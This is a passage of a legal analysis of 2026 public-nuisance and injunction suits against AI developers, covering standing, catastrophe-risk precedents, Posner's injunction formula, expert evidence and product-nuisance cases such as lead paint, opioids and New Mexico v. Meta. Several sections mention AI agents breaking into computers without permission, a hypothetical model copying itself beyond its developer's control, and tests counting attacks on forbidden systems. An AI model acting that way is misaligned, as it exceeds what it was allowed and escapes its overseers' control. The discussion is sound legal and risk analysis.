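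If the nonprofits found another ground, they would have to satisfy both the federal test for injury and the UCL's requirement of lost money. In the Ninth Circuit's *Arizona Alliance for Retired Americans v. Mayes* (2024), a three-judge panel held that voting groups could not challenge an Arizona election law by pointing to a frustrated mission and diverted resources. They had to show that the law directly affected their core activities. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, saying that *Hippocratic Medicine* had "broke[n] no new ground". A larger panel issued a new ruling in August 2026, in the Ninth Circuit's *AZ Alliance for Retired Americans v. Mayes* (2026). One judge wrote separately that diverted resources and a frustrated mission were still not enough, and he criticized the majority for not fully engaging with the Supreme Court's reasoning. He evidently thought the majority had left such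 groups too much room. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already read this theory of injury narrowly, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), a letter from a party that wanted the Ninth Circuit to do the same.

Moving the case to federal court might not get it dismissed, though. A defendant who moves a case there has to show that the court has jurisdiction, which includes the plaintiff's standing. The companies would therefore need to show that the nonprofits had an injury. If the nonprofits had none, the federal court would usually send the case back to San Francisco rather than dismiss it, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016).

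The companies would have a better chance of federal review after losing in state court. In *ASARCO*, the Supreme Court held that it could review a state court judgment because the judgment itself had injured the defendants, even though the original plaintiffs would have lacked standing in federal court. An order halting development would likewise give the five companies the kind of concrete injury that the nonprofits struggle to prove. However, the justices could review only questions of federal law.

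## How likely and how near the harm must be

Plaintiffs who establish standing must still persuade a judge that the danger is real enough to justify an order. Judges usually ask whether the harm would be irreparable and, separately, whether it is too speculative. Human extinction would plainly be irreparable, since no one would be left to receive damages, so the dispute is about proof. When the alleged harm is a catastrophe, the two questions reduce to how probable and how soon the harm must be before a court will act.

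The fullest answers come from anticipatory nuisance cases, in which plaintiffs sue before an activity has begun or done damage.

### The landfill at Wilsonville

In 1977 SCA Services was running a landfill for hazardous chemical waste in and beside the village of Wilsonville, Illinois. It packed most of the waste into steel drums and buried them in trenches about 15 feet deep. The waste included cyanide, arsenic, mercury and PCBs, industrial chemicals that damage the nervous system and may cause cancer. An abandoned coal mine lay 312 feet below. The state's environmental agency had approved the site. The village sued that April. The trial began seven weeks later and took 104 days.

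A mining engineer testified for the village that the ground over the mine would sink and crack, letting water reach the waste. When he poured green dye into a crack on a nearby farm, it reached a trench 10 feet away within 25 minutes. A biochemist testified that an explosion, a fire or a release of poisonous gas was likely if enough oxygen reached the buried chemicals, as he believed it could. He could not write out the exact reaction or say when it would happen or how large it would be. The company's experts replied that any sinking would be slight and that fire retardants in the waste would prevent a fire. One of them called the landfill the most advanced in the country.

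In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a waste site and dig up everything in it. The judges accepted the company's argument that a court could act only if there was a "dangerous probability" of harm. They found harm "highly probable" because the waste could escape through an explosion, through the soil, through cracks in the sinking ground or over the top of flooded trenches, but did not say how probable each route was. The judges gave little weight to the site's state permits, because the agency that issued them had relied on company data that proved wrong at trial.

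The case is a weaker precedent than it looks for stopping a purely future danger. Trucks had already spilled toxic liquids on the main street, and residents had complained of dust and of odors that burned their eyes. The court reasoned that a nuisance already existed and only the damage was still to come. The order also followed a full trial with a 13,000-page record, and no judge has a record like that when deciding a motion for a preliminary injunction.

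The court was lenient about timing, though, and did not ask for a date when the waste would escape. SCA meant to leave the waste there permanently, so the judges wanted a site that would be safe "now, or in the future". Another mining engineer testified that the ground sinks, on average, about 40 years after a mine closes. This mine had closed in 1954, and cracks had already appeared half a mile away.

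A plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe could argue that the date that matters is the last moment when a court can still prevent the harm, which could come long before the harm itself. If a model copied itself to computers its developer did not control, no later order to the developer would bring it back. To get an order before trial, the plaintiff would have to show that the last moment to prevent the harm was likely to come before judgment. The danger must be nearer for an order issued earlier in the case. Under the federal rule that Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs* reprints, a judge may issue a restraining order without notice only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate harm will occur before the other side can respond.

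Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result in *Wilsonville* but wrote separately because he thought "highly probable" was too strict a test for the worst dangers. He argued that the more severe the harm, the lower the probability a court should require. Otherwise, a company doing something extremely dangerous could continue until it had brought a whole community to the edge of disaster. He would have closed the landfill on considerably weaker evidence. No other judge joined his opinion, so it isn't binding, but the Restatement takes a similar view of injunctions against threatened harm. Plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe are most likely to quote Ryan's opinion.

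### Engineered bacteria

Federal judges once stopped a new technology on much less evidence of danger. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which then reviewed many gene-splicing experiments, approved a University of California plan to spray plants with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which opponents of the Large Hadron Collider later tried to use.

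In May 1984 a trial judge ruled for the group, finding that NIH had begun approving such releases case by case without the necessary environmental study, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (ELR) summary *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984). In February 1985 the D.C. Circuit agreed that NIH had not adequately assessed whether the experiment needed a full environmental impact statement (ELR, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985). The appeals court kept the experiment on hold but lifted a wider ban on approving other releases.

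Nobody had proved that the bacteria would probably hurt anyone, but the Act required NIH to look for dangers before approving a release. A court could enforce that duty without making its own estimate of the danger. The delay lasted only until regulators had done more work. In March 1986 another federal judge in Washington upheld a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency for testing altered bacteria (ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986)), and scientists carried out field tests in California in 1987.

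The plaintiffs might not get such an order today. The Supreme Court pointed out in *Winter* that a judge can order a missing study without stopping the activity. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), it overturned a nationwide ban on planting genetically modified alfalfa, which a judge had imposed until the Department of Agriculture finished an overdue impact statement. The Court held that the ordinary test for an injunction applies in such cases.

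The Act also applies only to federal agencies, and the 2026 suits are against private companies. The nearest equivalent for frontier developers is SB 53. It requires the largest ones to assess catastrophic risks and summarize the results when they deploy a new model. If a developer skipped its assessment, a judge could order it to do one before deployment, as in the bacteria case, without having to decide how dangerous the model was.

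### Fears that judges found too remote

Courts have more often refused to act on fears of future harm. In *Nicholson v. Connecticut Half-Way House* (1966), neighbors of a planned home for released prisoners predicted crime and falling property values. A trial judge stopped it from opening, but the Supreme Court of Connecticut reversed because the neighbors had only speculated. In *Fink v. Board of Trustees* (1966), an Illinois landowner objected to a dam and to a plan to discharge sewage into a stream that crossed his land. The court refused to stop the dam but barred the discharge. A Kentucky appeals court wrote in *Maupin v. Stansbury* (1978) that the "remote possibility" of a feared wrong does not justify a temporary injunction, and that doubtful cases should wait for trial.

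*Missouri v. Illinois* (1906) has more in common with the AI suits because a state sued and the science was unsettled. Chicago had opened a canal that carried its sewage toward the Mississippi, and Missouri said that typhoid germs would reach St. Louis, more than 350 miles downstream. Experts disagreed about whether the germs could survive the journey. Justice Holmes wrote that the harm had to be "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved" before the Supreme Court would intervene between states. The Court dismissed the case but left Missouri free to sue again with better evidence. Holmes was cautious because the dispute was between states, so his reasoning does not apply directly to Florida's suit against OpenAI. But a judge who hears credible experts on both sides may well require similar proof.

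The Reserve Mining Company was dumping 67,000 tons of waste a day from its Minnesota iron ore plant into Lake Superior, where Duluth got its drinking water. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos. In April 1974 a trial judge closed the plant, but the Eighth Circuit suspended his order within days. In 1975 the full court held that the plaintiffs had raised a reasonable medical concern but had not shown that harm was more likely than not. It interpreted the federal water pollution law, which applied to discharges "endangering" health, to cover potential harm of this kind. The court required the company to clean up its discharges within a reasonable time but let it keep operating while it did so.

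This approach would suit a judge who took the danger from AI seriously but doubted that a catastrophe was near. The judge could require better safeguards by a deadline and let development continue in the meantime. The approach is weaker for AI because the risk of cancer from fibers builds up over years, so delaying the cleanup by a few months would cause only part of the damage, while a catastrophic loss of control over AI might happen all at once, before the deadline.

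Judges rarely attach numbers to words such as "likely" and "remote", but Justice John Paul Stevens did in a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer could not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. He was writing about when an agency may regulate, and a court would probably require a higher risk before issuing an injunction with no regulation to enforce. Still, most serious estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe this century are above one in a billion and many are above one in a thousand, so plaintiffs could cite his opinion as evidence that judges do not always demand a risk above 50 percent.

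### Judge Posner's formula

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote the trade-off down as an inequality. A maker of surgical staplers had tried to drop its distributor, and the distributor had won a preliminary injunction that kept the contract going. Posner upheld the order. He wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if

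P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

- P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial.
- Hp is the irreparable harm that the plaintiff will suffer if the judge refuses the order.
- Hd is the irreparable harm that the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it.

The inequality compares the expected costs of the two possible mistakes, as California's balancing of interim harms does.

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning on the merits. The probability of a catastrophe belongs in Hp, as part of the expected loss. A plaintiff could have a 90 percent chance of proving that a company broke the law and still have almost no evidence that the breach would kill anyone.

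In an invented example, P is 0.1 and a year's delay would cost the developers $50 billion. The right side of the formula is 0.9 × $50 billion, or $45 billion, so Hp must exceed $450 billion. If the order would remove a 0.1 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss, Hp is $10 billion and the plaintiffs fail. If the possible loss is $1,000 trillion instead, Hp is $1 trillion and they succeed. The following table shows these two cases and three variations, all with a delay cost of $50 billion.

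| Chance of winning (P) | Chance of catastrophe removed by the order | Size of the loss | Hp | Hp must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $450 billion | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | $450 billion | Grant |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | $1,000 trillion | $100 billion | $450 billion | Refuse |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | about $50 trillion | Refuse |
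| 0.9 | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10 billion | about $5.6 billion | Grant |

In the third row, rivals outside the lawsuit keep building dangerous models, so the order removes only a tenth of the risk. The companies will probably emphasize this point strongly. Florida wants an order against OpenAI alone, which might do little to reduce the chance of a catastrophe if other developers are close behind.

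The fourth row shows how the nuisance rule can defeat a plaintiff even when the formula appears to favor one. A court that follows the *Wilsonville* majority will require plaintiffs to prove at trial that harm is highly probable. Plaintiffs who can prove only a 0.1 percent risk will almost certainly lose, so P is close to zero, and even a $1 trillion expected harm is too small. If the court follows Justice Ryan, a small chance of an enormous loss could be enough to win, and P rises. Which view the court adopts therefore matters more than the size of Hp. It matters much less to the nonprofits' hacking claim, because whether an agent broke into a computer without permission does not depend on how likely extinction is.

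When a claim will probably succeed, such as one over a specific breach, the plaintiffs need to show only about $5.6 billion of expected harm (last row).

### Why the arithmetic troubles courts

The first two rows of the table have the same legal claim and the same chance of catastrophe. They differ only in the size of the loss, for which there is no authoritative figure. A loss of $1,000 trillion is about $125,000 for each of the 8 billion people alive, which is low by the standards economists use for valuing lives. A judge who chose a higher figure would halt the industry over a smaller risk, and an appeals court would have no obvious way to tell whether that choice was wrong.

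Posner faced this problem in a book about catastrophes, in which he weighed the costs and benefits of a particle accelerator on Long Island. He put the annual probability that it would destroy the Earth at 1 in 10 million. He put the loss at $600 trillion by valuing each of 6 billion lives at $50,000 and doubling the total to account for future generations. After discounting the loss to $500 trillion, he found that over ten years the accelerator would cost $100 million more than it was worth.

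Johnson redid the sum in the same 2009 article that describes the collider suits. Posner had admitted that he "plucked" the accelerator's annual benefits of $250 million "out of the air", so Johnson used $350 million. He also valued each life at $35,000. The $100 million loss became a gain of $1.1 billion. He then tried other assumptions:

- Valuing each life at $5 million, as economists commonly did from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, gives a loss of $30 quadrillion.
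- Counting everyone who might live before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable gives $3.87 septillion, a number with 25 digits.
- Under American tort law, which generally awards nothing for death itself, an instant end of the world might cost nothing.
- Treating the loss as infinite makes every probability above zero, even one in a trillion, enough to justify an order.

Johnson concluded that this kind of calculation is little help in a case about the end of the world. He is right about extinction, but his conclusion is a little too broad for AI, because some of the harms plaintiffs fear, such as an attack on a power grid, have costs that economists can estimate.

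Defendants can also use large numbers, and neither side's figures would be easy to disprove. A developer could say that delay carries a 0.1 percent chance of losing benefits worth $1,000 trillion, perhaps because a new model would have helped prevent a pandemic. Hd would then rise from $50 billion to $1.05 trillion, and the plaintiffs in the second row would need to show $9.45 trillion of expected harm instead of $450 billion.

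Even before Posner's opinion, the Eighth Circuit had rejected a rigid mathematical test in *Dataphase Systems v. C L Systems* (1981). According to a summary by Hall Approved, it held that plaintiffs do not always need a better than even chance of winning, but must show a threat of irreparable harm under any version of the test. A judge who follows that approach can dismiss a remote catastrophe as no real threat before comparing the harm to each side, but the judge has then found the probability too low without explaining what figure would have been enough.

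### Johnson's proposal

Johnson wanted judges to avoid two errors he thought they were likely to make. If they refused to hear such cases because the science was too hard, scientists alone would judge whether their own work was safe, and if they halted anything they did not understand, anyone with a complicated enough story could stop research. He proposed that judges leave the physics to physicists and examine the people and institutions behind the safety assurances, because courts are used to judging whether witnesses are careful, biased or mistaken.

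He divided the inquiry into four parts, any one of which could justify an order:

1. The underlying theory may be wrong. New theories, and theories that experts are still actively disputing, deserve less confidence.
2. The work may contain errors, such as bad data, software bugs or wrong assumptions.
3. The organization may be prone to groupthink, in which people's wish to agree keeps them from noticing problems.
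4. The people giving assurances may have something to gain.

Johnson thought that CERN, which built the collider, did badly on all four. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators could not make black holes in the foreseeable future, and two years later others showed that the collider might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, but a leading theorist doubted this. In 2008 it relied on observations of eight white dwarf stars, and the observations of five of them came from a single paper. Both authors of the main safety paper had ties to CERN. Johnson did not think a disaster was likely, and did not say that a court should stop the collider. He wanted a judge to take testimony and order discovery before deciding.

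He borrowed the mathematical part of his case from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. They pointed out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that the calculation is right. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the expert's argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

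Suppose an expert puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and the real risk is one in 10,000 if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. A disaster may still be unlikely if the argument is flawed, so the result depends heavily on the one-in-10,000 figure, which is also a guess.

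Much of this applies well to AI. Researchers have no settled theory that predicts what a more capable model will do. Developers do much of their own safety testing, employees often hold shares whose value depends on new models, and competition gives managers a reason to want favorable results. Johnson's worry that physicists with doubts would stay silent to protect their careers applies less well, because AI researchers have resigned and publicly accused their former employers of recklessness. A judge in an AI case would therefore have less reason to suspect a false consensus.

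The main problem is that Johnson does not say how much doubt justifies an injunction. Every ambitious project involves conflicts of interest and new science, so judges who followed him strictly might stop many harmless ones. The collider has run for most of the years since, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. Johnson could reply that a good outcome does not prove the gamble was wise. Even so, his method led him to raise an alarm about a machine that nearly every physicist considered safe.

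His method also helps plaintiffs less when the defendants admit the danger. It was meant to discount confident assurances of safety, which several leaders of AI companies do not offer. Plaintiffs in an AI case need evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and the Oxford equation can also lower an alarming estimate if the argument behind that estimate may be flawed.

### The rules for expert witnesses

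Plaintiffs will need experts to connect today's models to a future catastrophe. In federal court, Rule 702 requires the side calling an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 made this burden explicit because judges had sometimes left these questions to juries. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the theory is testable and peer reviewed, how often the method produces errors, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

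Johnson thought *Daubert* was useless in the collider case. The only real test of the feared disaster was to run the machine, and most of the people whose acceptance counted wanted it to run. AI risk is easier to study. Researchers can place a model in a simulated network and count how often it attacks systems it was told to leave alone, and another laboratory with access can repeat the test. These tests would probably satisfy *Daubert* as evidence about the model tested. An expert would still have to explain why the results apply to a more powerful model that does not yet exist.

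The suits pending in November 2026 are in state courts. Florida's supreme court adopted the *Daubert* standard in 2019. California judges screen expert testimony under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which a small maker of dental implants sued over a failed clinical trial. Its expert predicted that the company would have become one of the world's leading manufacturers without the university's mistakes, and estimated its lost profits at up to about $1 billion. The Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge had properly excluded that prediction as speculative. The AI companies will say that an expert who reasons from a few hacking incidents to the end of civilization is speculating in a similar way.

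Judges usually relax these rules somewhat before trial. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that judges decide preliminary injunctions with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than at trial. Federal judges often consider statements that they would exclude at trial, but give them less weight. A judge could therefore consider an expert's warning early, but would also see the companies' replies and could find it hard to choose between them without cross-examination.

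### What experts have forecast

Forecasts that plaintiffs might offer vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

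The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which participants discussed their estimates and tried to persuade each other. Afterward, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, put it at 0.38 percent. Superforecasters' records mostly concern events a year or so away, so they don't prove skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

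A lawsuit also needs a shorter time frame. Spreading the experts' 3 percent evenly over the 78 years to 2100 gives about 0.04 percent a year. If extinction costs $1,000 trillion, one year's expected loss is about $385 billion, just short of the $450 billion that the plaintiffs need in the example above. The superforecasters' estimate gives about $49 billion. But the risk may not be spread evenly. If the experts' entire 3 percent fell within the next ten years, the expected loss would be $3 trillion a year, and the plaintiffs would easily meet the threshold. The timing of the danger matters at least as much to an early order as its total size, and long-range forecasts like these give a judge little help in judging the timing.

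Prominent scientists disagree even more sharply. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Two months earlier, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told the Wall Street Journal that such warnings were "complete B.S." The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and about 100 experts helped write, recorded that some experts considered a loss of control implausible and others considered it likely. All of these statements predate the 2026 break-ins, which may have changed some minds.

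Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in July 2024 that policymakers should not rely on estimated probabilities of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. Nobody has comparable records or theory for extinction by AI, so an estimate mostly reflects the judgment of the person making it. A defendant's lawyer would probably use this argument to try to exclude an expert's estimate under *Sargon* or Rule 702.

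It is a good reason not to put Hinton's percentage into Posner's formula, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. The judges in *Wilsonville* had no number either. They had experts who could describe how the waste might escape, and physical evidence, such as the green dye, that parts of their account were true. AI plaintiffs would probably do better to offer the same kind of evidence than to ask a judge to choose among forecasts.

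### Incidents, risk reports and admissions

The break-ins of 2026 are the closest equivalent to the dye. For the hacking claim, they could be enough to show that more break-ins are likely before trial, particularly if developers are still testing similar agents. For the extinction claims, plaintiffs would also need evidence that a future model could do far more damage, that its developer would fail to contain it, and that nobody else could stop it in time. Each step is plausible, but all three together are less likely than any one of them. If a judge gave each step a 20 percent chance within the year, and the steps were independent, the combined chance would be 0.8 percent. The chance would be higher if the steps were linked, for example because a model able to do great damage would also be harder to contain.

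Developers' risk reports can fill some of these gaps. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models then in use, such as Claude Opus 4, would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not quite negligible. Johnson pointed out that a court could read a similar phrase from CERN's physicists, "no risk of any significance", as zero or as one in a trillion, with opposite results if the loss is infinite. A judge would want Anthropic to explain what probability it had in mind and what would change its view. SB 53 makes the question more concrete by defining a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A report on harms of that size would be far more useful to plaintiffs than one on extinction.

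Courts treat a party's own words differently from expert testimony. A plaintiff can generally use an executive's public statements against the company without showing that they rest on a reliable method, so Amodei's 25 percent estimate could be admitted against Anthropic even though a hired expert's identical guess might not be. It would not be evidence against Google or Meta. California largely limits the rule to people with authority to speak for the company, which covers a chief executive but perhaps not a researcher.

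Once a statement is in evidence, a judge still has to decide how much it proves. Even from Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" in the very near term, a judge cannot tell whether the danger would arise before trial. If the case reached an evidentiary hearing, the plaintiffs could ask to question him under oath about how many months he meant, what evidence he had seen, and which safeguards would have changed his mind.

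## Whether a lawful product can be a public nuisance

The suits against AI developers rely heavily on public nuisance, and even strong evidence of danger will not help a plaintiff whose legal claim fails. Traditional nuisance cases concerned landfills, sewage works and other sites that polluted their surroundings. ChatGPT, by contrast, is a lawful product that people choose to use. Since the 1990s governments have brought nuisance claims over other lawful products, including cigarettes, guns, lead paint, opioids and social media, and judges have disagreed about whether nuisance law applies. They disagree mostly about whether the harm affects a public right, whether the defendant controlled the product when it did harm, whether the defendant caused harm that came about through other people's choices, and whether its conduct was unreasonable.

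### Lead paint

Rhode Island sued companies that had made lead pigment because old lead paint poisons children who swallow its flakes and dust. In 2006 a jury found three of the companies liable for a public nuisance, and the state estimated that the cleanup would cost $2.4 billion. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island overturned the verdict on 1 July 2008. It held that each child's right not to be poisoned at home is an individual right, and that harm to many children does not turn it into a public right like the right to use a river. It also held that the companies had no control over the paint by the time it hurt anyone, so they, unlike landlords, could not stop the harm.

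California's courts went the other way. A trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove lead paint from homes in ten cities and counties. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a state appeals court upheld the ruling only for homes built before 1951. The sum fell to $409 million, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. The appeals court regarded housing as a resource the whole community depends on. It asked whether the companies had helped create the hazard, regardless of who controlled the paint. Merely making and selling the paint would not have been enough, but the court found that the companies had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing that it could poison children.

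### Opioids

Opioid cases were a harder test of the theory because federal regulators had approved the painkillers and doctors had prescribed them. In August 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million for misleading doctors about the risks. He later cut this to $465 million after finding an arithmetic error. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma reversed the judgment on 9 November 2021, for reasons much like Rhode Island's. It found no public right at stake and noted that Johnson & Johnson could not control how doctors and patients used its pills. The justices also worried that a company could stay liable forever for a product it no longer sold.

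Pharmacies had a harder time in court than manufacturers. On 10 August 2022 Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco held Walgreens liable for a public nuisance in the city. Over about 15 years its pharmacists had filled hundreds of thousands of suspicious opioid prescriptions without the checks that drug laws require. Walgreens settled for $230 million in 2023, before he decided how much it owed. In November 2021 a state judge in Orange County, applying the same California nuisance law, had ruled for four opioid manufacturers, finding that the local governments had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. A manufacturer's advertising does harm only after a doctor decides to prescribe the drug, whereas a pharmacist hands over the pills and can refuse.

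In Ohio a jury found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable to two counties, and in August 2022 a federal judge ordered them to pay $650.6 million over 15 years. The appeals court asked the Supreme Court of Ohio whether state law allowed the claim. On 10 December 2024 the state court answered that it did not, because the Ohio Product Liability Act had abolished public nuisance claims based on the sale of a product, including claims that asked only for abatement. The legislature had amended the Act in 2005 and 2007, after the same court allowed Cincinnati to bring a nuisance claim against gun makers.

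In the longest-running dispute, Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County sought about $2.5 billion from the three largest drug distributors, which they accused of shipping some 81 million pills there over eight years. On 4 July 2022 Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors. He thought West Virginia nuisance law did not cover the sale of opioids, and he blamed the volume of pills on doctors who had prescribed in good faith. The Fourth Circuit asked West Virginia's highest court to settle the legal question, but that court declined to answer in May 2025. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit reversed Faber, holding that state law could reach the distributors' conduct and that a court could make them pay toward undoing the harm. It sent the case back to the trial court, where a judge would have to decide the facts again before Huntington could win any money.

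### Statutes, common law and settlements

Only the Ohio case was decided under a statute that dealt with product claims directly. Rhode Island's judges interpreted the common law, the law judges build up from case to case, and the Fourth Circuit predicted how West Virginia's judges would interpret theirs. Oklahoma's and California's statutes define a public nuisance in nearly the same words, so the wording does not explain the different results. Oklahoma's justices read their statute in light of older cases about crimes and property, and California's judges did not accept that limit.

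Ohio's decision is therefore weak evidence of what a court should do in a state without a similar statute, but it shows that a legislature can end these suits. Florida's legislature did this for guns in 2001, when it barred the state and its local governments from suing over the lawful sale of firearms. That law doesn't cover software, but legislators could pass one that does if they thought a nuisance claim against OpenAI was illegitimate.

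Most opioid money came from settlements. Johnson & Johnson and the three distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion nationally in a deal finalized in February 2022, three months after Johnson & Johnson had won in Oklahoma. Within a month of beating Huntington at trial, the distributors agreed to pay other West Virginia communities $400 million. Companies settle even when they are winning because thousands of claims remain and one bad verdict could cost more than the settlement. A settlement shows that defendants took the risk of losing seriously, and it often brings changes in conduct. But it does not bind other courts, and the defendant usually admits nothing. Florida settled its opioid case against Walgreens for $683 million during trial in May 2022, so the case produced no nuisance ruling that could help the state against OpenAI.

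### School districts against social media companies

According to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026), more than 40 states and over 1,300 school districts have filed public nuisance suits against social media companies. The districts say the companies designed their apps to be addictive and left schools to deal with anxious, distracted and bullied students.

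Two judges in California reached opposite conclusions about such claims in 2024. In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state court cases in Los Angeles, dismissed the districts' claims, reasoning that their costs resulted from injuries to individual students. Later that year Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland and applies the laws of many states, allowed most of the districts' negligence and nuisance claims to proceed. She was deciding only whether the districts would have a case if everything they alleged were true.

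The litigation in Kuhl's court continued after the nuisance claims failed. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The verdict supports one of the main arguments against product nuisance claims, that injured people can sue for themselves.

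### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won the first nuisance judgment of this kind. He sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023, and the court split the case into two phases. In the first, a jury found that Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of testimony on public nuisance without a jury.

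Judge Biedscheid ruled against Meta on 6 August 2026. His reasons, given in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), rely on a comparison that Meta had offered in its own defense. Meta argued that a court may order the owner of a polluting factory to stop the emissions and clean up, but may not close the factory. Biedscheid agreed. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

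Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as the right to clean air or water. Biedscheid answered that the harm had spread from the platforms into public institutions. An assistant principal in Albuquerque testified that students checked social media constantly in class. A psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for psychiatric beds. Biedscheid also relied on a 1940 case in which the New Mexico Supreme Court found that a man practicing medicine without the necessary skill threatened the whole community, although no land or public place was involved.

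The evidence on causation was mostly statistical. Zachary Ward, a health scientist testifying for the state, analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He estimated that 21 percent of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Three of Meta's experts said the research did not establish causation, but Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive. Because Ward's figures covered social media in general, Biedscheid relied on another expert to connect them to Meta, and on educators who said that Instagram caused them the most trouble. The link to Meta was harder to prove because far more American teenagers used YouTube every day (73 percent) than Instagram (50 percent), and a state witness identified Snapchat as criminals' main platform for sexual extortion. Following *ConAgra*, Biedscheid held that a company can be liable for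 a nuisance to which others also contributed.

In May the state asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, including $420 million for treatment. He rejected a 15-year plan because it would have covered harms that did not yet exist. He allowed five years instead and reduced the amount further because other companies shared the blame.

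He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users in New Mexico. Among other things, Meta must:

- limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across the two platforms
- stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours
- hide counts of "likes" from them by default
- never recommend a minor's account to an unconnected adult
- have a person review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours
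- prevent its AI chatbots from engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions with minors

The judge refused to restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, partly because of legal protection for online speech. Also, only Meta was before him, and restricting features the whole industry used would damage one company and send teenagers to its rivals. He thought such rules should come from the legislature or the executive.

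This is one trial judge's decision, and no other court has to follow it. Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The order's five-year term pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### The $942 million and the $18 billion

When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, news reports cited $942 million as a sign of what they might win. That figure combines New Mexico's $375 million in penalties with the $567 million fund. Newsroom America attributes the whole amount to a consumer protection strategy, but the fund, about 60 percent of the total, came from the nuisance claim. The $375 million is therefore the better comparison for the eight states' consumer protection suits. Both amounts are relevant to Florida, which has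 also pleaded nuisance.

Meta could pay up to $18 billion under a settlement announced on 26 August 2026. According to Business Standard's *Meta's $18 billion social media settlement*, Meta promised about $12.7 billion, mostly over ten years. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube make comparable payments and, along with Snap, adopt similar limits for teenagers. Texas made a separate deal for $1 billion. Another 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories could receive up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026).

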